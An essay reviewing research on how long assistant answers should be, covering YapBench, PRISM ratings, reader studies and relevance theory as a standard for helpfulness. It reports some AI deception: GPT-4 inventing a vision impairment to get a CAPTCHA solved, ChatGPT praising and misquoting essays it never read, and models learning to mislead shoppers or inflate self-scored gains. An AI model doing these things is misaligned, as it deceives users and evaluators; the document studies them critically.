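YapBench, the benchmark that Borisov and colleagues introduced in 2026, measures how much assistants write when a short answer is enough. It has 304 prompts in English: 60 are unclear or empty of content, such as "help" or "42", 126 ask for a single fact, and 118 ask for one line of code or a command. For each, the researchers wrote a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest that is still correct and clear. For "Who wrote 1984?" it is "George Orwell", and for an unclear prompt it is a brief request to clarify. The score for a response is its excess length in characters:

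score = max(0, length of response − length of minimal answer)

A model's overall score is the average of its median scores in the three categories. Borisov and colleagues tested 76 models available around the end of 2025. Some of the results are below.

| Model | Overall | Unclear prompts | Facts | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 190 | 50 | 21 |
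| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 218 | 51 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 101 | 273 | 9 | 21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 226 | 335 | 87 | 257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 540 | 391 | 196 | 1,033 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 |

At about six characters per word, an average reader needs four seconds to read Claude Opus 4.5's excess text and a minute to read GLM-4.5's. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the lowest score. Excess length rose only slightly with release date, with a correlation of 0.21 across 57 models, so newer models are not necessarily wordier. The same model could also be brief in one category and long in another. GPT-5 added almost no excess text to its answers to factual questions but a good deal to its answers to unclear prompts. When the prompt was just "42", Gemini 3 Flash covered molybdenum, the baseball player Jackie Robinson and Spider-Man before asking what the user had in mind.

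The results depend on what the researchers considered sufficient. They chose the prompts, wrote the minimal answers and reviewed them internally, rewriting or dropping prompts on which they kept disagreeing. This makes the benchmark consistent, but it also removes the cases where people differ about how much to say. The benchmark also doesn't measure the value of the extra text. If "No." were the minimal answer about the museum, adding that it next opens on Tuesday at ten would count as 49 characters of excess, the same as 49 characters of flattery. Because they considered the questions easy, Borisov and colleagues did not check whether responses were correct, so a wrong one-word answer would get a perfect score.

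They also sent each prompt on its own, with no earlier conversation or developer instructions, which is not how most people use these models. They suggest that training on preferences may explain the excess, but they did not examine any reward models. In a later version, they plan to add tasks where detail is useful, such as teaching, so that a model can't do well only by always giving the shortest answer.

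## How much length and detail people prefer

Assistants may be wordy because people rate longer answers higher. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) looked for this preference in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people in 35 countries talked to language models and rated the answers. Participants wrote their own prompts, so the ratings come from the people who wanted the answers rather than from a reward model, which may have its own length bias.

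### Ratings of answers to the same prompt

Participants first scored how important seven qualities of an AI's answers were to them, such as being factual, safe or creative. They then had a median of six conversations each, some on any topic they liked and others about their values or a controversial issue. Up to four models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participant scored each answer from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 of these answers.

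They compared each answer only with others to the same message, so that generous raters and easy questions could not distort the result. Their model has roughly this form:

score = conversation average + Σ (weight × feature) + model effect + position effect

The last two terms adjust for which language model wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen. A program measured twelve features of each answer's text. A feature's weight is the number of points associated with an increase of one standard deviation in that feature, which is a typical difference between answers to the same message. The table shows some of the weights.

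| Feature | Points per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Length | 5.56 |
| Similarity in meaning to the prompt | 3.69 |
| Lists and headings | 1.93 |
| Freedom from defects such as cut-off sentences | 1.58 |
| Warnings and caveats | 0.05 |
| Names and numbers per 100 words | −0.51 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 |

Length had the largest weight of any feature. In a typical conversation, the best and worst answers were 52 points apart, so a difference of one standard deviation in length corresponds to about a tenth of that gap.

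A preference for longer answers doesn't show that people reward length itself, because longer answers usually contain more information. Participants saw longer answers as more factual and informative. But with length held constant, names and numbers had a slightly negative weight, whereas we might expect a positive one if participants were rewarding information. Names and numbers are a crude measure of information, though, because a clear explanation may contain neither.

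In later turns, participants rated two answers from the same model, and the weight of length fell to 1.84. The other main weights also fell by about half or more, so the drop is weak evidence that length in particular mattered less.

A bigger limitation is that the answers were short. The median was 57 words, which takes an average reader 14 seconds, and a length cap cut off about 13% of the answers mid-sentence. Many of them could probably have used another sentence or two. The ratings therefore don't show whether people want 600-word answers, which take two and a half minutes to read. Chen and colleagues' model also could not have found a point where answers become too long, because it uses the logarithm of the word count. Going from 50 words to 100 raises the predicted score as much as going from 100 to 200, and the score never stops rising.

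### What people ask for

After each conversation, participants could comment in their own words. Chen and colleagues searched these comments for explicit requests and found that 24% of participants asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, while 7% asked for shorter ones. More participants also praised detail (32%) than brevity (12%).

A hand check of a sample suggests that the search caught only about a fifth of each kind of request, so the true shares are probably higher. The check found many indirect requests, such as a wish for more examples. Because the search missed both kinds at similar rates, the finding that more people wanted longer answers is more reliable than either percentage. That finding is also unsurprising given the median length of 57 words.

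Participants who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight when rating answers, and those who asked for longer ones gave it more. Taken literally, the estimate implies that someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would give length a weight of about zero, though hardly anyone can have done so. The link was weaker but still clear when Chen and colleagues used only comments from earlier conversations.

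However, comments on the same conversation had no detectable relation to how much length counted in it. Perhaps such comments mostly reflect what the answers lacked. Someone who has just read four thin answers may ask for more detail no matter which one they liked best.

The relative importance that participants said they gave to the seven qualities did not predict how much length influenced their choices. However, those who gave a high absolute score to answers that reflect their values rewarded length somewhat less, which the researchers had not expected. The survey never asked about length, so these results don't show that people don't know what they like. A participant who chose an answer for being informative may have described their impression correctly without noticing that length contributed to it.

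### Liking an answer and using it

Ratings also don't show whether someone read the whole answer. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Google watched people ask chatbots their own health questions and then interviewed them. In one round, the 11 participants tended to scan the longer answers for what they needed, but when asked about length, they still tended to say they valued long, comprehensive answers.

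This isn't necessarily a contradiction, because someone who scans an answer spends much less effort than its word count suggests, and a longer answer is more likely to contain the part they want. But scanning had a drawback here. The chatbots' answers included questions meant to narrow down the user's problem, and only one of ten participants answered any of them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one thought they were rhetorical. In an earlier round, where people more often read the whole answer, nearly everyone had replied to such questions. The placement of the questions also differed between the rounds, so length may not be the only cause.

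The same project shows that people will accept extra effort if they expect a better answer. Eight of the ten participants in the earlier round preferred a chatbot that spent at least four turns asking questions before it answered. In a larger test, 130 people compared ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash with a version trained to ask such questions, with the questions shown in a separate column from the answer. They found the second version more helpful and better suited to their situation, although conversations with it averaged 4.5 turns instead of 3.7. They had no clear preference about which to use next time.

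Length can also make people trust an answer more than they should. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked participants to estimate the probability that a language model had answered a question correctly. Most of the questions were too hard for participants to answer unaided, so they relied largely on the model's explanation. In one set of experiments, with 179 people, the researchers varied how long the explanation was and how confident it sounded.

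The model always chose its answer before it wrote the explanation, so extra words could not make the answer more accurate. Participants were still more confident after reading longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. As with flattery, people can value an answer more without gaining more from it. Participants' estimates did become more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence, with explanations of uncertain answers opening with a statement of uncertainty.

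Maehigashi and Yamada found in *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance* that the effect of length can level off. Participants chose routes with advice from an AI, which explained its advice in Japanese. Explanations of 100 and 300 characters both raised trust and acceptance compared with no explanation, with no significant difference between the two lengths. In a second experiment, people accepted advice more often with 300 or 1,000 characters than with 50. Because choosing a route was partly a matter of taste, these results can't show whether the extra acceptance was justified.

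People may catch mistakes best in medium-length answers, according to *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed 24 people GPT-5's answers to 15 reasoning problems, after changing seven of the answers to have a wrong conclusion but leaving the reasoning intact. Participants spotted the wrong conclusion an estimated 54% of the time in medium-length answers, 25% in short ones and 31% in long ones.

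This is weak evidence. Each problem came with an answer of only one length, and the seven wrong answers were split among three groups, an average of just over two per group. The problems with medium-length answers may simply have been easier to check. The estimates are also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 36% to 71% for medium answers and from 17% to 49% for long ones. The longest answer had only 150 words.

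### What changes the preferred length

#### The question

The kind of question makes a clear difference. For *Quantifying Human-Perceived Answer Utility in Non-factoid Question Answering*, Cambazoglu, Baranova and colleagues (2021) asked 12 people for 28 questions each, mostly from their search histories. Four of each person's questions were factual, and the rest were open, such as requests for advice or comparisons. Every question got one answer from another participant and one from Google. The person who asked it then rated how useful each answer was and how far it had each of twelve qualities. The table gives the rank correlations between some of these qualities and usefulness.

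| Quality | Open questions | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Covers every aspect of the question | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Correct | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Detailed | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Brief | 0.37 | 0.13 |

For factual questions, the correlations for detail and brevity were not statistically significant. Only 96 answers were to factual questions, so a moderate correlation could easily have gone undetected. But the difference in length suggests that people prefer shorter answers to factual questions than to open ones. Answers that people found useful averaged 134 characters for factual questions and 252 for open ones.

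Cambazoglu and colleagues defined a brief answer as one without redundant information, so an answer could be both brief and detailed. In people's ratings of answers to open questions, detail and brevity were positively correlated (0.34). People evidently distinguish detail from padding, although some of this correlation may come from a tendency to rate a good answer highly on everything.

The people who wrote the answers also estimated how useful the answers would be, but their estimates had a correlation of only 0.16 with the askers' ratings. Judges who rate answers to other people's questions may likewise be poor at predicting how useful the askers would find them.

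#### The occasion

*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) reviews studies of how people want assistants to behave, as part of a benchmark that tests whether assistants can remember such preferences. One of these studies, by Haas and colleagues (2022), found that no single style of voice assistant reply was best for everything. For most requests, shorter replies felt about as helpful as longer ones and at least as efficient. But when people set timers and reminders, they found bare confirmations the least helpful, probably because "OK" doesn't tell them whether the assistant heard the right time.

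In 2025, Yu and colleagues asked people to imagine getting a restaurant recommendation from a chatbot. A wordier recommendation made them more comfortable with their decision if they were eating with friends, but not if they were eating alone. In a second study, the benefit appeared only when they knew little about their companion's tastes. The extra detail seems to have helped when people had more to worry about.

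In PRISM, length also mattered more in conversations about controversial topics, by 1.68 points per standard deviation, and when the participant's own message was long.

#### What the reader knows

Li and colleagues describe two studies that measured how people felt about explanations for beginners. Neither found that experts preferred less explanation, although the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps beginners can hinder experts, suggests that they should. In a 2026 study by Schott and colleagues, a chatbot that gave advice on laptops explained each technical term in a sentence. Novices felt they had learned more, while experts' ratings did not change. August and colleagues found in 2024 that people new to a research topic preferred plain-language summaries, while those familiar with it rated all versions about the same.

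An assistant that isn't sure what its user knows therefore has some reason to include a short explanation. This may not hold for longer explanations, because the experts in these studies had little to skip. A nurse may react differently to several paragraphs on what a beta blocker is.

#### The person

Chen and colleagues found that people differed consistently in how much length affected their scores, and that these differences were larger than for any other feature. The average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people, on a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spread their scores. The weight varied about as much between conversations with the same person. If both kinds of variation are normally distributed, about 9% of people would generally prefer the shorter of two otherwise similar answers, and extra length would lower the score in about 17%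 of conversations.

These people are hard to identify. Chen and colleagues split each participant's conversations into two halves and estimated from each half how much weight the person gave to length, but the two estimates had a correlation of only 0.02. Their basic model, which treated everyone alike, correctly predicted which of two answers a person would score higher 65.8% of the time. Adding that person's comments about length and formatting from other conversations improved this by only 0.13 percentage points, while a better model that still treated everyone alike improved it by 1.11 points.

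Personality tests don't seem to be a good way to tell how much length or detail someone wants. Haas and colleagues found that personality did not predict how long people wanted a voice assistant's replies to be. In a 2019 study by Millecamp and colleagues, even some people who enjoy thinking called explanations of music recommendations unnecessary. Being able to open a chart explaining each song made people who enjoy thinking less confident in their playlists, and made others more confident.

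Abukar, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking*, studied personality and task type together. They gave GPT-4.1 three styles. Twenty-six people, mostly young men who worked in or studied computing, used one style to plan a trip to Turkey, another to choose a phone and the third to check claims about a detox diet. The table shows how much participants trusted each style, how willing they were to rely on it and the average length of its replies.

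| Task | Extraverted, 146 words | Neutral, 115 words | Conscientious, 90 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 5.62 | 4.50 | 5.03 |
| Phone | 4.72 | 5.94 | 4.97 |
| Diet | 5.12 | 4.58 | 5.53 |

The longest replies scored best for travel and the shortest for the diet, but length alone can't explain these scores. For travel, the shortest replies scored higher than the medium ones, and the versions also differed in warmth, structure and how they asked questions. Participants' comments suggest that these differences mattered too. Some found follow-up questions useful when they planned the trip but irritating when they just wanted a phone, and one wanted "more technical dialogue, less emotions".

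Participants' own personalities did not reliably predict how much they wrote or how many questions they asked. But the more extraverted they were relative to their conscientiousness, the more they trusted the extraverted version over the conscientious one. Each combination of task and style had only about nine participants, so these results are better treated as a reason to run a larger study than as a guide to which people want which style. Participants strongly agreed that they would like to choose the style themselves.

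### How far the results support relevance theory

Relevance theory predicts that people will prefer answers with more worthwhile content. The ratings of answers to open questions fit this prediction well, because people found complete, correct and detailed answers the most useful. The PRISM ratings fit it too, but they fit equally well with the explanation that people simply took length as a sign of quality.

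In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, longer explanations raised people's confidence in an answer even when the added length had no bearing on whether the answer was right. Relevance theory can account for this reaction, because readers presume that a writer's extra sentences are worth reading, and a justification can strengthen a false belief as easily as a true one. But the result is a problem for using people's preferences to measure relevance, since only worthwhile changes in belief should count.

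There is less support for the prediction that people will like an answer less the more effort it takes. The PRISM answers were too short to test this well, because doubling the typical answer adds only 14 seconds of reading. A 2016 study of film recommendations by Willemsen and colleagues, which Li and colleagues also review, provides better evidence. Longer lists gave people more to like but made choosing harder, which cancelled out the gain in satisfaction. A short, varied list was about as satisfying as a long one and took less effort. However, the effort included choosing between films, not just understanding the list, so the study is only partly comparable to reading an answer.

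Several results don't fit this prediction easily. Experts did not mind explanations they didn't need, participants in the health study praised long answers that they only scanned, and brevity had no clear link to usefulness for factual questions, where redundant text is hardest to justify. A defender of the theory can reply that a one-sentence explanation takes an expert very little effort, and that scanning keeps the effort of a long answer low. Both replies are plausible, but they need evidence about what people read. An experiment could give people padded and concise versions of an answer to their own question, record their eye movements and test what they learned. If people who read every word still preferred the padded version, and learned nothing more from it, that result would count strongly against the theory.

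Nearly every study found that preferences depend on context. This only weakly supports relevance theory, because any theory that allows people to want different things would predict it. Stronger support comes from results where what readers don't already know determines who should benefit more. For example, the theory correctly implies that novices should benefit more than experts from explanations of technical terms, and that diners should benefit more from detail when they know little about their companions.

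The finding that length counted for more after a long prompt is much less useful, because the opposite result would have been just as easy to explain. Someone who writes a long message may have a complicated problem and be willing to read a long answer, or may have described the problem so precisely that a short answer is enough. The same is true of controversial topics, where some people want to hear every side and others have already made up their minds.

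## Using the trade-off as a standard for assistants

Even if relevance theory predicted people's preferences perfectly, developers would still need a reason to use it as a standard for assistants. The theory describes what utterances lead hearers to expect, and Wilson and Sperber recognise that dishonest speakers raise the same expectations as honest ones. A swindler's letter about an unclaimed inheritance conveys the same presumption of optimal relevance as an honest solicitor's, but only the solicitor's letter helps the recipient.

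### From description to standard

Young children presumably expect an utterance to be as relevant as it seems. Competent adults know that a speaker may be wrong about what matters to them, or may only be trying to seem relevant, so they can understand an utterance by asking how the speaker wanted it to seem. A reader can understand the swindler's letter this way, but a helpful answer has to have real effects on its reader that are worth the effort of reading it.

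No assistant can guarantee this. Suppose the station's live feed wrongly shows the 5:40 train running half an hour late, and the travel assistant passes this on to the commuter. The answer is unhelpful because the commuter believes it and misses the train, even though the assistant made good use of the evidence it had. A developer therefore has to judge each answer by its actual effects, and the assistant by how well its answers turn out on average.

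Clause (b) of optimal relevance needs a bigger change, because it excuses the communicator for leaving out whatever they are unwilling to say. *Conversational Implicatures* lists conforming to social expectations and respecting taboos among the preferences this allows for, and these seem harmless. But an assistant's preferences come largely from the company that built it. Suppose a rail company's assistant has information about a coach that would get the commuter home sooner, but leaves it out because the company wants to sell train tickets. Its answer could still be the most relevant one it was "willing" to give.

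Deleting "willing" would go too far, because the assistant would then have to reveal another passenger's booking to anyone who would find it relevant. A better clause would require the most relevant answer the assistant can produce, except for answers it withholds for reasons the developer could openly give the reader. This would allow the assistant to protect another passenger's privacy but not to secretly promote train tickets. If the company openly says that its assistant covers only trains, the commuter can look for coaches elsewhere.

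The openness matters because readers can rarely tell that an assistant has left something out. If someone stays silent when you ask a question they can obviously answer, you can conclude that they are unwilling. But a fluent answer about trains gives the reader no such sign that anything is missing.

None of this explains why an assistant should meet the standard. *In Conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2023) also starts from an analysis of communication when asking which norms conversational agents should follow. One possible argument is that anyone who openly asks for your attention invites you to expect a return on your effort, and it is fair to hold them to that, much as we hold people to promises. This argument relies on an idea of fairness that relevance theory doesn't supply, and it assumes that an assistant's answer carries the presumption of relevance.

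### Does a chatbot's answer carry the presumption?

In relevance theory, the presumption of relevance comes from a speaker's intentions. If I quietly leave my empty glass where you will see it, hoping you will offer me a drink, I have influenced you but not communicated with you in the theory's sense. Communication requires both an informative intention, to inform you of something, and a communicative intention, to let you know that I intend to inform you. If a chatbot has neither, its answer can influence a reader, as the glass does, without communicating in this sense.

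Some philosophers go further and deny that a chatbot's sentences mean anything. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that a speaker's intentions determine what words mean on a given occasion, and that language models lack the attitudes needed to form such intentions.

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, agree that chatbots probably have no communicative intentions. They point out that a reward model's scores need not favour any particular message. For example, a chatbot that agrees with everyone might be asked whether P or Q is right by someone who thinks it's P. It answers "Yes, it's P" when P is right and "Yes, it's Q" when Q is right. The reward model may simply give higher scores to answers that contain the word "yes".

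But Stone and Stojnić deny that meaning requires such intentions. In their example, a doctor accidentally sends a nurse the message "Don't forget the test at 4pm", which was meant for the doctor's child. The nurse tests a patient at four and can fairly claim to have followed instructions. The message had a meaning although the doctor never intended to tell the nurse anything. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) likewise concludes that language models' outputs can be meaningful, drawing on theories that trace a word's meaning to a community's practice and its history of use.

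An answer can be meaningful without carrying the presumption. The doctor's message was meaningful, but the doctor had not judged it worth the nurse's attention.

Others think chatbots may have something like the required intentions. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a safety test in which GPT-4 asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot, the model wrote in its private reasoning that it should make up an excuse, and then claimed to have a vision impairment. This looks like a plan to make someone believe something specific. Stone and Stojnić reply to such arguments that written reasoning may make a system's output more coherent, but that the same reward model still guides that output. This reply seems hasty, because a plan that comes from training can still be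 a plan. Still, one lie told during a test is weak evidence that ordinary answers express intentions.

The presumption could also come from the developer. Stone and Stojnić note that an automatic sign at a railway station gets its meaning from its designers, who decided what it should display and when. Nobody decides in this way what a chatbot will say, but a developer can present its answers as worth reading without intending each sentence, just as a newspaper's owner vouches for articles they haven't seen. Sperber and Wilson (2015) argue in *Beyond Speaker's Meaning* that open communication covers a much wider range of acts than Grice considered, and offering people an assistant could be one of them. That would be enough for the argument from fairness, and the developer would be the one who owes readers answers worth their effort.

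### How readers treat a chatbot's words

Readers have to interpret chatbots, whatever the chatbots intend. The University of Oslo's *How do we understand machines that talk to us?*, a research plan from 2023, asks whether people interpret language models and human speakers in the same way. In *Conversations with Chatbots*, the puzzle is that chatbots appear to handle some implicatures although in theory they shouldn't be able to produce any. Maione (2026), in *Relevance Theory and LLMs*, asks whether only the human user is mind-reading in these exchanges. Relevance theory may be able to accommodate such cases, since *Beyond meaningNN and ostension* argues from within the theory that people also use pragmatic inference on things that nobody intended to communicate.

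Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2024) tested how far readers extend this kind of inference to a chatbot in *Capable but not cooperative?*. Forty people played a game in which each message supposedly came from ChatGPT. Suppose the sender can choose only "red", "green", "circle" or "triangle", and sends "red" when the screen shows a red square, a red circle and one other object. A sender who meant the circle could have said "circle", so "red" probably refers to the square. Readers of "George has a big cat" use similar reasoning to rule out a tiger.

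Participants divided 100 points among the objects according to how likely each was. Someone who saw no difference between the square and the circle would give them 50 points each.

| Supposed sender | Average points for the square (or its equivalent) | People who explained the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 70.8 | 17 of 40 |
| ChatGPT | 60.4 | 11 of 40 |
| Four-year-old child | 56.8 | 6 of 40 |

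Participants read more into messages from an adult than into the same kind of message from ChatGPT. Yet when Mayn and colleagues explained the inference afterwards and asked whether ChatGPT was capable of it, most were confident it was. People may consider ChatGPT able but not cooperative. Alternatively, many participants may have missed the inference until the researchers explained it, and then judged it easy. The figures for the adult and the child also come from an earlier experiment, and most participants had little experience of ChatGPT.

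Users' expectations of computers have probably changed over the past decade. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) says that people used to adapt to their computers but now expect a competent machine to have adapted to them. It also warns that users may ignore a message that leaves too much for them to fill in. In an experiment reported in *How humans process language (they think) is machine generated*, people believed sentences labelled as AI-generated even when they doubted the source.

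An assistant should answer explicitly, because readers may believe what it states but miss what it implies. It shouldn't rely on them to notice what it leaves out. If someone asks whether they can use a ticket on the 6:40 when it's valid only on the 5:40, "You can't use it on the 6:40" is safer than "It's valid on the 5:40", even though a cooperative human speaker could convey the same thing with either.

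### Helpfulness as advancing a project

The philosophy paper *What's Wrong with Unhelpful Comments?* (2022) explains helpfulness in terms of the projects that conversations serve. Some unhelpful comments demoralise the people behind a project, some pull the conversation away from it, and some show that the speaker hasn't made enough effort to think. Calling such a comment unhelpful can bring the conversation back to the project and stop the comment from getting more attention than it deserves.

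Relevance theory can explain much of this. A comment that changes the subject usually has few effects the hearer cares about, and a thoughtless one has few effects at all. Demoralising comments are harder to explain. Suppose someone about to open a café asks for help with the menu, and an assistant adds that many new cafés close within a few years. The remark is true and easy to understand, and it may well matter to them. But if they have already signed the lease and allowed for the risk, it could discourage them without improving any decision.

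However, a good answer sometimes has to interrupt a project. If the lease forbids cooking, the assistant should mention this before it suggests any dishes. A defender of the project account can fairly reply that the real project is to run a successful café, not to write a menu, but then someone has to decide which of a person's projects an answer should serve. Relevance theory leaves the same question open when it requires conclusions to matter to the hearer. The two accounts therefore work better together, with the person's projects determining which changes of belief are worthwhile and the trade-off determining how much to say about them.

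### What the reader knows and wants

A developer could apply the amended standard in five steps:

1. Estimate what the reader already believes and what they want.
2. Draft several answers and predict which true and useful changes each would make to the reader's beliefs.
3. Estimate how much effort each answer would take.
4. Choose an exchange rate between effects and effort, and pick the answer with the best balance.
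5. If the reader's aim is too unclear for any answer to do well, ask a question first.

Language models may have more information about what a user wants than their answers suggest. People who share a finished project often get a critique when they wanted recognition. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, looked for this difference inside six models with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In all six, the probe could distinguish whether the sender wanted recognition or evaluation, but three of the models still failed to act on the difference by default. The models' internal activity also distinguished wanting support from wanting help.

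The remedy for such failures may be to train models to use what they have already inferred rather than to infer more. But knowing whether someone wants praise or criticism is much easier than knowing what they already believe. Stone and Stojnić cite doubts about whether chatbots track people's mental states or just respond to superficial cues in the text. A long history with one user helps only up to a point. A nurse who asks what a beta blocker does may want the answer for a patient's leaflet, in which case it should suit what the patient knows, not what the nurse knows.

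### What an answer would change

KL divergence takes no account of truth. One way to build in the truth condition is the logarithmic score, which statisticians use to judge forecasts. If t is the true answer to a question that the reader cares about, then:

gain = log₂ [probability of t after reading / probability of t before reading]

Suppose a reader thinks the museum is equally likely to be open or closed on Monday, and it is in fact closed. An answer that raises their probability of "closed" to 99% gains them 0.99 bits. A false answer that lowers it to 1% loses them 5.64 bits. The KL divergence is 0.92 bits in both cases.

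The logarithmic score also gives no credit for confusing the reader first. Suppose an answer convinces the reader that the museum is open and then corrects itself. The KL divergences of the two changes in the reader's beliefs add up to 7.4 bits, as if the mistake had made the answer very informative. The logarithmic scores are −5.64 and 6.63, which again add up to 0.99.

To use this score, the developer needs to know the true answer, which questions the reader cares about and what the reader believes. A language model could estimate those beliefs by playing the part of the reader, but training could then reward the assistant for influencing the estimate instead of informing the reader. If the assistant supplies the estimate itself, it can score better by overstating the reader's ignorance. For example, if it puts the reader's initial probability of "closed" at 10% instead of 50%, the same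 answer appears to be worth 3.3 bits instead of 1. The score would then reward padding, such as explanations of things the reader already knows.

A separate model could estimate the reader's beliefs before the assistant writes anything. That would prevent this trick, but the assistant could still learn to write answers that the separate model wrongly predicts readers will understand or believe. The model's predictions need checking against what readers actually understand and believe.

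### Scoring answers by their outcomes

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, train chatbots on feedback that evaluators give after seeing a simulated outcome, instead of straight after reading the answer. In their main test, a shopper asks a chatbot about three products. The chatbot has a table of their features and prices, while the shopper has to rely on what it says. Liang and colleagues score the shopper's decision as follows:

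- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying a product that lacks what the shopper needs scores −1.
- Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough scores 0.8.

Suppose the shopper needs a television with an 8K screen and none of the three has one. If the chatbot admits this, the shopper buys nothing and scores 0. If it falsely says that one has an 8K screen, and the shopper believes this is the cheapest one that does, the shopper expects to score 1 but scores −1. The lie therefore rates 1 point higher than the truth if the shopper gives feedback before the purchase, but 1 point lower if the shopper gives it afterwards.

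When Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily but the average score fell below zero, meaning the shoppers would have done better to buy nothing. With feedback after the outcome, both satisfaction and scores rose. A study with human participants also found improvements in both. Although the training covered only shopping, the models trained on feedback after the outcome also did better on TruthfulQA and on tests covering fabricated facts, sycophancy and privacy. Immediate feedback made the model worse on such tests than it was before training.

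An evaluator who has just read an answer predicts its consequences from beliefs that the answer has influenced. In the hindsight method, a language model that has not seen the conversation predicts the consequences instead, and these predictions determine the score. Liang and colleagues show that this removes the chatbot's incentive to mislead evaluators about the future, because nothing it writes can change the predictions. This holds even if the same model writes the answer and makes the predictions.

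The chatbot can still exploit the predicting model's mistakes, even if it can't influence them. If the model wrongly predicts that cheap televisions last ten years, training will reward the chatbot for steering shoppers towards cheap televisions. Hindsight based on simulations is only as accurate as the simulation, so a developer would have to compare some of its predictions with what happened to real customers.

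How much of the outcome evaluators see also matters. A shopper who learns only that the new television is 8K won't know that a suitable one was available for half the price. Showing evaluators some of this information reduced the gap between satisfaction and the true score, and showing them all of it reduced the gap further.

For relevance theory, the method is a promising way to find out whether effects are real. But the evidence comes mainly from small models and simulated shoppers, on tasks where researchers had defined success in advance. A question asked out of curiosity may never lead to a decision that can be scored, so a developer would have to test the reader's knowledge later. The score also ignores effort, and simulated shoppers don't get tired of reading. A page about televisions scores the same as one sentence if both lead to the same purchase.

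### Effort, stopping and asking

For the third step, a developer could estimate reading time, adjust it for the reader's likely expertise and add the time for any follow-up questions, so that an answer doesn't score well just by leaving the work to the reader.

Since there is no general rule for how much effort a given benefit is worth, the assistant could let readers decide how much to read. It can put the main conclusion first and the details after it, in order of importance, so that someone in a hurry can stop early. This works well for the museum's opening hours, but badly when readers can't judge what they would miss by stopping. A warning about a dangerous drug interaction belongs in the first sentence, however short the answer, because a reader who doesn't know about the danger has no reason to look for it.

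When the reader's aim is unclear, the assistant can guess, cover several possibilities or ask. Suppose someone asks how to get to the airport without saying where they are. Directions from the right starting point are worth 10 units and any others are worth nothing. Each set of directions takes 1 unit of effort to read, and answering a question from the assistant takes 3.

| | Two starting points, equally likely | Ten starting points, equally likely | Ten starting points, one with an 80% chance |
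|---|---|---|---|
| Give directions from the likeliest | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Give all the directions | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask first | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Asking is best only in the middle column, where there are too many possibilities to list and none is likely enough to guess. This result depends on the assistant's probabilities and on the reader noticing the question. Some people in Google's health study missed questions that came with a long answer, so a question the assistant needs answered should usually stand alone.

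### What the trade-off leaves out

Someone who asks how to poison a neighbour without being caught could get an answer that is true, brief and exactly what they wanted. It would be highly relevant to them, because relevance theory counts only effects on the reader, not harm to the neighbour.

Defenders of the standard can reply that helpfulness was never meant to be an assistant's only goal. OpenAI's researchers listed it alongside honesty and harmlessness when they described InstructGPT, as Stone and Stojnić recall. On this view, safety limits which answers the assistant may give, and the trade-off chooses among those that remain. This is convincing for serious harm to others, since nobody would think that saving the poisoner a few seconds of reading offset any of the harm. But the limits have to come from something other than the trade-off, and they affect ordinary answers too. A developer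 who forbids too much will make the assistant useless, even if it applies the trade-off perfectly to the remaining answers.

Autonomy is harder to separate from helpfulness. Suppose someone is deciding whether to take a job abroad, and an assistant correctly predicts that they would be happier at home. The assistant could bring about the better outcome by mentioning only the drawbacks of moving, all of them true. Benz's method of choosing the answer that leads to the best action seems to favor this selective answer, and feedback on outcomes could reward it.

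Relevance theory offers a partial defence. A reader who presumes that the assistant gave the most relevant answer it could will falsely conclude that moving has no important advantages, and this counts against the answer. But people may want to make up their own minds even when someone else could reliably do it for them. The amended clause (b) helps here, because an assistant could hardly tell its reader that it left out the advantages to steer them.

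Comfort seems to fall outside the trade-off. Kwon describes people who share a raw late-night thought with a model and get a wellness check, when they may have wanted someone to listen rather than new information. Defenders of the standard can count comfort as another effect, and Wilson and Sperber allow for positive effects beyond new conclusions, such as improvements in memory or imagination. A person might also gain the true belief that others have felt the same way.

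The truth condition still excludes flattery. Stone and Stojnić discuss a 2025 exchange in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT called one "a stunning piece" without having retrieved it, and later quoted lines she had never written. Any comfort from such praise rests on the false belief that ChatGPT has read the work. Stone and Stojnić add that redesigning chatbots so that such statements became true would not be an improvement. If they are right, an assistant shouldn't give some answers even when they are true and welcome.

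Hidden learning benefits can count as positive effects. If comfort and independence count too, almost any answer that someone likes may qualify as relevant. A developer can limit this by deciding before testing which effects count for a given kind of request, and measuring each one separately from user approval. If a user is upset, for example, the developer might ask them the next day how they feel.
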